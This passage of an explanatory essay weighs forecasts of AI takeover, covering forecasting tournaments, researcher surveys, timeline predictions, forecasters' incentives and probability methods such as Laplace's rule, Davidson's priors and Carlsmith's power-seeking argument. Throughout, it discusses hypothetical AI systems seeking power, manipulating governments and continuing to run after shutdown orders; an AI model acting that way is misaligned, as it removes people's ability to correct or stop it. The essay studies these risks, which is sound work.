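| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| AI specialists | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| Nuclear and biological specialists | 2% | 1–4% |
| Specialists in existential risk generally | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

The AI specialists' median was about eight times the superforecasters', but the intervals overlap because there were so few AI specialists. Knowledge of AI can't explain the whole difference, because the nuclear and biological specialists' median was also about five times the superforecasters'. People who study disasters for a living may understand how disasters happen, but they may also have chosen the work because they already thought disasters likely.

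The organisers gave participants four months and paid them for arguing well as well as for forecasting well. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's view. They find this hard to explain if participants were patiently weighing the evidence. It is easier to explain if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when nobody will be able to embarrass them if their forecasts turn out wrong.

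Two other findings fit that explanation. The participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range, where results would soon come in. They also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be, which counts against their judgement of other people but doesn't show that their own estimates were too high. Someone can also hear an argument fairly and still reject it. A superforecaster may start from how rarely species like ours have met with disaster, and a specialist from the difficulty of controlling something cleverer than its makers. No fact that turned up in those four months would have settled which starting point was right.

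#### The first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer, including four about AI. Three of these concerned scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions on long passages of text). The fourth was about when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard systems reached in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had thought the actual results unlikely.

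| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these were yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' Brier score would be about 0.82 and the experts' about 0.58. The experts did better, but both groups did much worse than someone who answered 50% every time, who would have scored 0.25. The four results aren't really independent. Language models improved much faster after 2022 than people expected, and that one surprise probably accounts for most of the error.

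The experts may have done better on AI because they expected more of technology in general. In climate technology, their higher expectations made them less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. The experts' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air was 0.6 million tonnes a year, the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. People who work on a technology or follow it closely know why it might succeed, but they may think less about who will pay for it.

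Over all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose average performance would have ranked at about the third percentile of the participants. But individual participants did not beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change or extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

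The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than one person's forecast, which is a good reason to prefer a group's forecast to a celebrity's. The median may also have been slightly more accurate than predicting no change, but it didn't beat extrapolating the trend. Taking the median helps only with errors that differ from person to person, and on AI nearly everyone was wrong in the same direction.

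Accuracy on the early questions has so far not shown whose long-range estimates to trust, though the organisers had hoped it would. They divided the participants into quarters by accuracy and found no significant link between accuracy and views on any of the long-run risks. A reader therefore can't dismiss the worried specialists as bad forecasters, or the calm superforecasters as people who don't understand AI. The next large batch of results is due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%.

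### What AI researchers expect

The tournament included only a few dozen AI specialists, but AI Impacts has asked thousands of researchers for their expectations in four surveys since 2016. Its staff write to everyone they can reach who recently published at leading AI conferences or, since the 2023 survey, in one leading journal. They ask each person for three estimates, such as the years by which a machine has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. They then fit a curve to each person's answers, average the curves, and report the year when the average reaches 50%.

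AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, a rate of about 10%. After excluding responses from people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580.

| Survey | Respondents | Even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Even chance that every occupation can be automated |
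|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The date for high-level machine intelligence, the survey's name for machines that can do every task, moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in 14 months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Researchers were right to take notice of ChatGPT, but if one product can shift the date that far, the earlier date was much less certain than it looked, and so is 2042. Respondents' views on an intelligence explosion changed much less. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median answer was that the argument for one had about an even chance of being broadly correct. But respondents disagreed widely. In 2016, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 29% put the chance above 60%, and 26% put it at 20% or less.

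Surveys can give similar dates even when experts have come to expect the same event sooner. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that experts asked in 2012 and 2013 expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040–2050. That is close to the date in the latest survey, but Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could do most jobs as well as a typical person, which is far easier than the latest survey's standard of doing every task better and more cheaply.

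#### How much the wording matters

The gap between the dates for tasks and for occupations has narrowed, but in the 2024 survey it was still 56 years. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap exists. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering, those asked about occupations had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job may well have led them to choose a later date.

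A smaller change in the question also affects the forecast. In 2023, half of the respondents named the year in which the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 50%, and the rest gave the chance for particular years. The first method gave 2040, 17 years away, and the second gave 2057, 34 years away. For a third method, respondents estimated how much of the way to human level their own branch of AI had come since they joined it, and AI Impacts extrapolated from their answers to get 19 years.

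In its broadest question about extinction, AI Impacts asked respondents for the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% in 2023 and 10% in the 2024 survey. The average was higher, at 18.3%, because some people gave very high probabilities. Portfolio combines this question with two similar versions and reports that 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% at 25% or more.

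The question behind these figures covers both human extinction and a future in which people survive but have permanently lost control, though the press often reports the figures as the chance that AI will kill everyone. Nobody knows how respondents divided their 10% between the two outcomes. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, says there is some evidence that extinction is the smaller part.

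People also find it hard to express very small chances. The tournament's organisers gave one group examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked for their estimates of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than when people answered in percentages. Grace doubts that this explains the survey results, because someone who thinks the chance is one in a million and wants to write a whole number would presumably write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Her reply is persuasive about the median, but it doesn't show that anyone can tell 5% from 1% on a question like this.

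Answers about the same disaster also depend on what other concerns respondents can consider. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 83% of respondents said the spread of false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern over the next thirty years, while under half said so of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main worry in an open question. A researcher can consistently think that extinction has a 10% chance and that fake videos will soon be a nuisance, but journalists who each saw only one of these surveys would give readers very different ideas of what researchers think.

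#### Who answers

A low response rate matters if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. Critics raised this concern about the 2023 survey, which had a 15% response rate. Grace replied that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that AI Impacts paid people to take part, and that about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. People put off by questions about extinction would have stopped partway. She also found that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of machines smarter than people gave a median 5% chance of extinction or something similar, the same as respondents overall.

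This is good evidence that a handful of anxious people didn't produce the 2023 result, but it can't show what the 85% who didn't respond think. Some of the known gaps in the sample also make the result understate concern. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did expected machines to overtake humans sooner and had a higher median estimate of the risk. People at the leading AI companies are probably also scarce in the 2024 survey, because those companies now publish much less.

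*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who attended an event on the subject at Harvard. Before it began, they put the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average, while researchers who were asked a very similar question in 2023 averaged 16.2%. Much of the difference probably arises because people who think AI might kill them are more likely to attend such an event.

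### What the current forecasts are about

More recent forecasts give dates from 2027 to 2050, and much of the spread comes from what each forecaster means.

| Source | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | An AI system does the coding for AI research as well as the best engineers, but faster and cheaply | 2027, in a scenario |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a set of tests, including a Turing test, a school mathematics exam and a video game | August 2028 |
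| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a two-hour Turing test, answers expert questions, writes programs and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

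Anyone can enter forecasts on the website Metaculus, and around 1,900 people have forecast each of its two events. Each event is defined by a list of tests, so it is easier to check than most, but a system could pass every test on either list and still be unable to run a hospital. The forecasts have also changed a lot. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* quotes a median forecast of 2039 from 2023 and one of 2031 from 2025.

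The AI Futures Project is a small group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Its *AI 2027* is a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research and then slip out of human control. The authors considered 2027 a plausible year, but when they published the story, several of them already thought there was an even chance that the events would take longer. Many readers still took 2027 as their prediction.

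The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* comes from a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in the industry and superforecasters, who answer new questions every month. The panel's dates are also easy to misread, because they assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median panellist gave that an 80% chance, so the experts' median date of 2050 suggests only about a 40% chance of AGI by then. The superforecasters now expect AGI slightly sooner than the experts do, although they were the sceptics in the 2022 tournament.

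Medians also hide a lot of disagreement among the experts. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarizing the panel's earlier results, notes that the most optimistic quarter expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 50% of sales of newly approved drugs in the United States in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expected 10%.

He also repeats a misleading figure from a careful survey. The Institute had reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but it had asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality. A panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate might still answer 23%, because he expected some colleagues to overestimate it. The Institute corrected its report after a reader complained, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* now has the correct wording.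 The method is useful because votes can be counted without an agreed definition of rapid progress. But its results, like the panel's dates for AGI, are forecasts of what experts will say.

At the other extreme, some researchers think AGI has already arrived. In October 2026 the website Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said it existed, while 52.4% said that reaching it would take a fundamental discovery. The poll is far too small to show much about researchers in general, but those who disagree about whether AGI already exists are unlikely to agree on when it will arrive.

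### Who gains from a prediction

Nearly everyone who makes a public prediction about AI has something to gain from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had a book to sell, and the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suits that purpose better than a hedged one would. The heads of AI companies need to raise very large sums, which is easier if investors believe that AI will soon be able to do everyone's job. Wladawsky-Berger notes that they predict human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, much earlier than the median expert on the Institute's panel does.

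It's less clear whether AI companies gain from frightening people. A firm that says its product might end the world is also saying that the product is extremely powerful, and strict rules can be easier for a large company to follow than for a small rival. But alarm also brings lawsuits, investigations and calls for a halt. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He expected people to suspect a publicity motive, and wrote that this was "not a marketing stunt". Someone taking part in a stunt would also deny it, but a stunt would be less likely to involve resigning and accusing both companies of acting irresponsibly.

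People who stay also have awkward incentives. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that the campaign group Palisade Research filmed with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Mary Phuong of DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. Her colleague Neel Nanda put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high, and said he would leave if he didn't think his work reduced it. He may be right that it does, but a person with a well-paid job would want to believe that. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, compared the odds to a coin toss. Palisade admits that it found its speakers through its own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented, so the interviews can't show what laboratory staff generally think.

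Critics have interests too. A professor who has said for ten years that language models are a dead end would be embarrassed to be wrong. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known critics, left Meta and founded a company that is trying to build AI by a different method, so he could now lose money as well as reputation if he is wrong. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* covers critics who object to AI Impacts' links with effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. They say this focus distracts people from discrimination and invasions of privacy that AI already causes. Researchers who study those harms compete for some of the same attention and money. Grace answers that her funding was easy to get and mostly goes to paying respondents, which would make little sense if she wanted a biased sample.

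#### Why a motive doesn't refute an argument

Testimony is useful to the extent that the person would be less likely to give it if it were false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI system is dangerous, and a researcher at the company says that it is. If she would say so 80% of the time when it was true and 20% of the time when it wasn't, the reader should raise his estimate to about 31%. But if her employer benefits from such warnings, and she would therefore give one 60% of the time even when the system was safe, he should raise his estimate only to about 13%.

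The same reasoning gives extra weight to people who speak against their own interests. If a researcher would lose her job for giving a warning, she might give it 40% of the time when the system was dangerous and perhaps 5% of the time when it was safe. A reader who had put the chance of danger at 10% should raise it to about 47% after hearing her warning. This is why Hinton's departure from Google made his warnings more credible. The silence of the researcher's colleagues is only weak evidence of safety, since most of them would have kept quiet either way.

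An argument is different, because a reader can check it without trusting the person who made it. I. J. Good's claim that a clever enough machine could design a cleverer one would be just as strong or weak if a computer company had paid him. Chan and colleagues, some of whom work for OpenAI and Anthropic, study an intelligence explosion with an equation that gives the same answer whoever works it out. Rejecting the equation because of their employers would leave their argument unanswered.

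Arguments about AI are hard to separate from testimony in practice, because they often depend on facts that only the companies can see. When Anthropic says that its systems did 26% of its research with only high-level supervision in August 2026, outsiders can check what would follow from the figure, but for the figure itself they have to rely on the word of a company with a great deal at stake. Sarma and colleagues therefore want people who forecast AI to be independent of the organisations whose future they predict, and they want outsiders to test the influential models. They also point out that the field has hardly any resolved forecasts by which to judge a forecaster's calibration. Until it has more, a reader who is told that an expert believes in a takeover by 2100 should want to know which parts of the expert's reasoning other people have been able to check.

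## How can a probability be put on such a prediction?

There are several ways to make a rough estimate of the probability that robots will take over before 2100, and each shows which assumptions the estimate depends on. Nobody can calculate this probability the way a casino calculates the odds at roulette. The takeover probabilities below illustrate the methods and are not meant as estimates of the danger.

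### Four claims that a stranger could check

Most early forecasts of AI did badly, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) suggests that vague targets may be the reason. It gives a counterexample from a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion in 1997. They could do this because chess players have ratings, but there is no such scale for taking over the world, so a forecaster first has to decide what would count in each of the four senses of "takeover".

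| Sense | Claim for 31 December 2100 |
|---|---|
| Machines surpass people in ability | In a published test, machines have beaten leading human specialists on at least 95% of 1,000 tasks drawn at random from the US Department of Labor's 2026 catalogue, manual work included. |
| Machines displace people from work | Under 10% of the world's people aged 25 to 54 do even one hour of paid work a week, and output per person is higher than in 2026. |
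| Machines escape human control | An AI system has kept running for five years after governments representing most of the world's people publicly ordered its shutdown, and it uses at least 1% of the world's computing power. |
| Machines replace humans as the dominant form of life | For ten years machines have decided how most of the world's land and electricity is used, and no parliament, court or other group of people has managed to reverse any of those decisions. |

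The second claim needs its condition about output because a war or a depression could otherwise make it true even if machines played no part. The fourth claim deals with the figurehead problem, because a human prime minister who signs whatever the machines decide has never reversed anything. Similarly, when Tetlock and colleagues asked about secession, they counted a breakaway region only if at least one other country recognised it, so they didn't have to judge its independence themselves.

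These criteria still have flaws. A machine that manipulated governments well enough would never receive a shutdown order, so the third claim would be judged false in one of the cases people fear most. If the fourth comes true, there may be nobody left who is interested in recording the result. The thresholds are also arbitrary, but anyone who prefers 80% to 95% can write that down now, before knowing which figure would favor their view.

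The four claims need separate probabilities. Machines that could run the planet could almost certainly pass the test in the first claim, so the fourth should get a lower probability than the first.

### Counting the years without a takeover

The simplest starting point is that none of this has happened yet. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked what someone who knew nothing about the universe, except that the sun had risen every day so far, should think about tomorrow. He assumed that the sun had the same chance of rising each day, and that before the first day every possible value of that chance was equally likely. From this he derived his rule of succession. For an event that has failed to happen in *n* years, the rule gives the following chance that it will also fail to happen in the next *m*:

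(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

The end of 2100 is 74 years away. If the count starts in 1956, when AI became a field of research, *n* is 70 and the chance of no takeover is 71/145, or 49%. The chance of a takeover is therefore 51%. If the count starts in 1863, when Samuel Butler wrote his letter about machines, *n* is 163 and the chance of a takeover falls to 31%.

The 20-point gap between these two calculations comes entirely from deciding which years count as failed attempts. Starting in 1956 seems more reasonable for the first claim, because hardly anyone was trying to build a thinking machine in 1863. But someone who believes, as Butler did, that machines evolve whether or not anyone intends them to replace us has reason to start much earlier.

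A worse fault of Laplace's rule is that it gives all four claims the same 51%, since none of them has happened. It would also give 51% for time travel if physicists had started working on it in 1956.

#### Davidson's repair

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to fix the idea's faults in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He forecast AGI, which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. That is close to the first claim, but it leaves out manual work.

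He pointed out that anyone who had used Laplace's rule in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. These odds are unreasonably high for such an ambitious project. The result also depends on how long the forecaster assumes each attempt lasts. If each lasts two years instead of one, the chance of success within ten years falls to 83%, and if each lasts a month, it rises to 99%.

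Davidson therefore let the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year. If that chance is 1 in *N*, his preferred version of the model gives a chance of 1 in (*N* + *n*) for the next year after *n* years of failure. The chance of no success in the next *m* years is then:

(*N* + *n* − 1) / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the special case where *N* is 2. With a larger *N*, each failure is less surprising and changes the estimate less, so the starting date matters less. The table applies the formula to the period from 2026 to 2100.

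| Chance of success in the first year | By 2100, counting from 1956 | By 2100, counting from 1863 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 51% | 31% |
| 1 in 100 | 30% | 22% |
| 1 in 300 | 17% | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 6% |

People arguing about dates now mostly argue about how hard the task looked at the beginning. Davidson tried to settle the question by comparing AGI with four kinds of past case.

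| Reference class | First-year chance it suggests | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | More than 1 in 3,000; perhaps 1 in 300, or 1 in 50 on an optimistic view | Most |
| Developments that transform work and society | Less than 1 in 130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Less than 1 in 100, or on a stricter view less than 1 in 300 | Weakly |
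| Well-known mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least |

For the first class, he listed 11 successes of science and engineering, which took a median of 75 years. A list of successes is a biased sample, and he allowed for this in the 1-in-300 figure. The third class is a check on the method. If the same reasoning applied to ten technologies implied that several of them would transform the world every decade, something would be wrong with it. The conjectures have the best data, but they are a weak comparison because proving a theorem isn't much like building a mind.

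Davidson settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his best guess. He called all four arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

Davidson also answered people who would start counting years much earlier because humans have always tried to save themselves work. With a first-year chance of 1 in 100, moving the start from 1956 to 5000 BC cuts the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 0.22%. But people made far less technical progress in a year of the Bronze Age than they do in a year now. When he weighted each year by an estimate of the progress made in it, all the years before 1956 counted as 139 modern years, and the chance rose to 5%.

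The estimate also depends on what counts as an attempt. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, Davidson got a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 when he counted each calendar year as an attempt, 8% when he defined attempts by growth in researchers' total work, and 15% when he defined them by growth in computing power. The last two figures are higher because research work and computing power had been growing so fast that many attempts would fall within the next few years. After combining several versions, some of which allowed that AGI might be impossible, he put the chance of AGI by 2100 at 20%, with a low figure of 5% and a high figure of 35%.

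Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative priors*, a visual guide to the model, treats progress as a series of yearly attempts with the same unknown chance of success. A reader commenting on the forum version, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, thought it made no sense to speak of a "first trial" with a definite probability, and called the idea useless. This is too harsh. Research isn't a series of independent attempts, but Davidson also tried models in which researchers had to complete several steps in order, and after a few decades these models gave yearly chances within a factor of two of those from his main model.

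A more serious problem is that the model ignores how close machines already are to AGI. Davidson left this out on purpose, to work out what someone should believe if they knew only how much effort had gone into AGI and that it hadn't yet succeeded. In 2021 he thought the omission made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. The missing evidence has changed a great deal since then. AI researchers, who can take it into account, gave a claim similar to the first an even chance of coming true by 2042 in their latest survey. Davidson's 20% is therefore a reasonable starting point for judging the first claim, but it needs adjusting for how close machines are now. It is even less useful for judging the other three claims, which also depend on employers, governments and the machines' aims.

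### From a yearly chance to a chance by 2100

Some people find it easier to judge the risk in a single year. A constant risk of 1% a year gives a total risk of about 57% over Lovelock's 84 years, using the formula 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*, where *f* is the yearly risk and *T* is the number of years.

Adding the yearly chances would give 84%. This is too high because it counts a future with two takeovers twice, though one is enough to make the claim true. The error is small when the total is small. Ten years at 0.1% a year, for example, give 1% by addition and 0.996% by the formula.

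If the yearly risk stays the same, a 20% chance over five years implies 36% over ten and 67% over 25. Few people add or average the yearly chances, and when Tetlock and colleagues compared their forecasters' answers for these three periods, the answers were closer to compounding the risk this way than to simple addition. But most people who saw a risk of 10% or more in the first five years raised their figures too little for the longer periods. Someone who gives 20% for five years and 30% for 25 either expects the danger to pass quickly or hasn't thought about the later years.

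The formula also makes forecasts over different periods comparable. Geoffrey Hinton's 2024 estimate of 10–20% over thirty years works out at about 0.4–0.7% a year. In September 2026 he called 10% over ten years not unreasonable, which is about 1% a year.

A constant rate is hard to believe here. Machines had no chance of taking over in 1970, and the chance in 2060 will depend on what people have built by then and whether they have learned to control it. Suppose the risk is 0.1% a year for ten years, 3% a year for the next twenty while powerful systems are new, and 0.2% a year after that. The total risk from now to 2100 is about 51%, almost the same as the 52% from a constant 1% a year. But with the varying rate, most of the risk falls between 2036 and 2056, which would matter a great deal to anyone planning for it.

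Uncertainty about the yearly risk also changes the total risk. Suppose there is an even chance that the yearly risk is 2% and an even chance that a takeover is impossible. The average yearly risk is 1%, but the chance of a takeover by 2100 is 39%, compared with 52% if the yearly risk were known to be 1%. The total is lower because extra years add no risk if a takeover is impossible, and each year without a takeover makes that a little more likely. Laplace's rule and Davidson's model both account for this, but the simple formula doesn't.

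### Breaking the claim into steps

A forecaster can also ask what would have to happen on the way to a takeover. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, then also at Open Philanthropy, did this for something close to the third claim. He considered systems that make plans and carry them out, understand what they could gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. He estimated the chance of each of six steps happening by 2070, assuming that all the earlier ones had.

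| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
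| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, one that ruins humanity's long-term prospects | 95% | 5.1% |

The sixth step is a moral judgement about a takeover that is assumed to have happened, so someone who only wants the chance of a takeover can stop at the fifth step, which gives 5.4%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He noted that a date later than 2070 would increase it.

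The steps are more useful than the total because they show where people disagree. Carlsmith also gave a three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave the same steps 85%, 95% and 95% in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. His total was 77%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%, and he thought even 77% was too low. They differ somewhat about whether anyone will build such systems by 2070, but much more about whether people could make them safe and contain the ones that weren't.

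In their exchange, Soares argued that ability can arrive suddenly. He said that an AI that had solved 90% of the problem of designing microscopic machines to kill everyone would not have 90% of the power of one that had solved all of it. Carlsmith replied that the first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet and improved over years. Much of the gap between 5% and 77% depends on who is right, which a reader who knows nothing about AI can't settle. Other people can also put their own numbers into Carlsmith's argument. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports that in 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment had superforecasters review the argument and give theirs.

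#### Does multiplying make the answer too low?

Errors in the steps build up. Carlsmith's total would have been 12% if he had put each of his first five steps ten points higher, and under 2% if ten points lower. When he tried low and high figures for every step, his results ranged from roughly 1% to 40%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the method is also biased towards low answers, and calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages at which Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination could fail. He put Trump's chance of winning it at about 2%, close to the 1.6% that six even chances multiply to, but Trump won.

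Yudkowsky had several complaints, which the programmer Jeff Kaufman sets out and answers in a blog post, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016), written in reply to being used as a bad example. People forget that each probability has to assume success at all the earlier stages. Even those who remember don't adjust enough, because a candidate who has survived four stages is stronger than anyone had supposed, and it is hard to allow for that in advance. Some routes to the result may also skip stages. And people dislike giving extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of stages will make anything look unlikely. Six stages at 70% each come to 12%, and twelve come to 1.4%.

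Kaufman had used the method to estimate the chance that someone could eventually revive him if his body were frozen after death. He replied that he had made each step conditional on the earlier ones and could see only one serious route to revival. He agreed that it is hard to imagine the earlier steps vividly enough, but he still thought breaking up a large question was better than guessing. Businesses do this all the time when they estimate how many people who see an advertisement will visit the shop, and how many of those will buy. That is a fair defence of the method for shops, which can soon check their estimates against sales, but nobody can check Carlsmith's steps that way.

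Carlsmith had anticipated much of this. He warned that he might not have adjusted his probabilities enough from step to step, and he called his total a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen without all six steps. He added a percentage point or two for such cases. He also pointed out that shortening the list doesn't solve the problem, because a forecaster who guesses the final probability directly may overlook how many things have to happen first.

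Experiments support him on that last point. In a 1974 passage quoted on the website Farnam Street, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman wrote that people tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of them will, because they start from the chance of a single event and don't adjust it enough. So someone who guesses the chance of the whole chain at once will probably guess too high, while someone who multiplies cautious figures for many steps may end up too low.

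*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains the opposite trick, which is to make an event look likely by listing many ways it could happen. If ten independent routes to a takeover are each given a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 65%. If the true figure for each is 2%, the chance is 18%. The length of a list of obstacles or routes is partly the author's choice. A sensible check is to divide the same claim into three steps and then into ten, and to distrust the answer if the resulting probabilities are far apart.

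### Adding a famous person's warning

Suppose a reader puts the chance of a takeover at 20%, then hears a famous scientist warn that one is coming. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which the warning should change the reader's estimate. It is easiest to use with odds, and a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. The reader multiplies these odds by the chance that the scientist would give this warning if a takeover were coming, divided by the chance that he would give it if one were not.

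A scientist who loves startling ideas might have an 80% chance of giving the warning if it were true and a 60% chance if it were false. Dividing 80 by 60 gives 1.33, so his warning raises the odds from 1:4 to 1.33:4, and the probability from 20% to 25%. A more careful scientist might also have an 80% chance of giving the warning if it were true, but only a 10% chance if it were false. His warning multiplies the odds by eight, from 1:4 to 2:1, and raises the probability from 20% to 67%.

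Lovelock had said with equal confidence that CFCs were harmless and that billions would die, so he seems closer to the first type. The 80% and 60% are invented figures, though.

For some warnings, the figures can be calculated from past forecasts instead of invented. Tetlock and colleagues published the counts for their nuclear specialists. Leaving aside answers of exactly 50%, the specialists gave a country more than an even chance of becoming a declared nuclear power in 51 of the 69 forecasts (74%) where it did so in the time allowed, and in 15 of the 789 (2%) where it didn't. A warning from people with that record would raise a reader's probability from 20% to about 90%. The 69 forecasts concern only three countries, though, so they are weaker evidence than 69 independent forecasts would be. No AI researcher, superforecaster or famous chemist has a comparable record on machine takeovers.

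Several warnings are weaker evidence than they seem if the people giving them did not reach their views independently. Warnings from five independent scientists of the first type would raise the reader's estimate from 20% to 51%. If all five were convinced by the same book, the reader would learn little more from them than from one, and would do better to read the book. He should also count the scientists who say that machines will not take over. A reader who raises his estimate after every warning and never lowers it after a denial will eventually become nearly certain of a takeover, whatever the truth is.

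### Signs to look for by 2031

A forecast for 2100 is easier to take seriously if its author says what should happen much sooner. The table lists some possible signs for the next five years.

| Claim | Would raise the estimate | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Surpass people in ability | A robot does a home carer's whole shift in houses it has never seen | AI models' success rates on office tasks stop rising for three years |
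| Displace people from work | Employment falls by a tenth in several rich countries while output grows | Most firms use AI for office work and still employ as many people |
| Escape control | An AI system keeps running on other people's computers for a month after its owners start trying to stop it | Outsiders secretly train harmful aims into models, and engineers find nearly all of them |
| Replace humans | A group of factories makes, powers and repairs its own machines for a year without staff | Automated factories still need people for most repairs |

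Evidence for one prediction may tell us little about another. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who were worried about AI and people who weren't, and asked what would change their minds. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, many gains in AI's abilities and its near-term effects on the economy wouldn't have affected the disagreement much. This is probably because both groups could expect a lot of progress and still disagree about whether it would end in disaster.

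The worried group would have learned most from progress or failure in making AI follow human intentions, and the sceptics from the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. So research that settled one group's doubts might not change the other group's views. The two groups also disagreed less about longer periods, which suggests that they disagree partly about when a disaster might come rather than whether it will.

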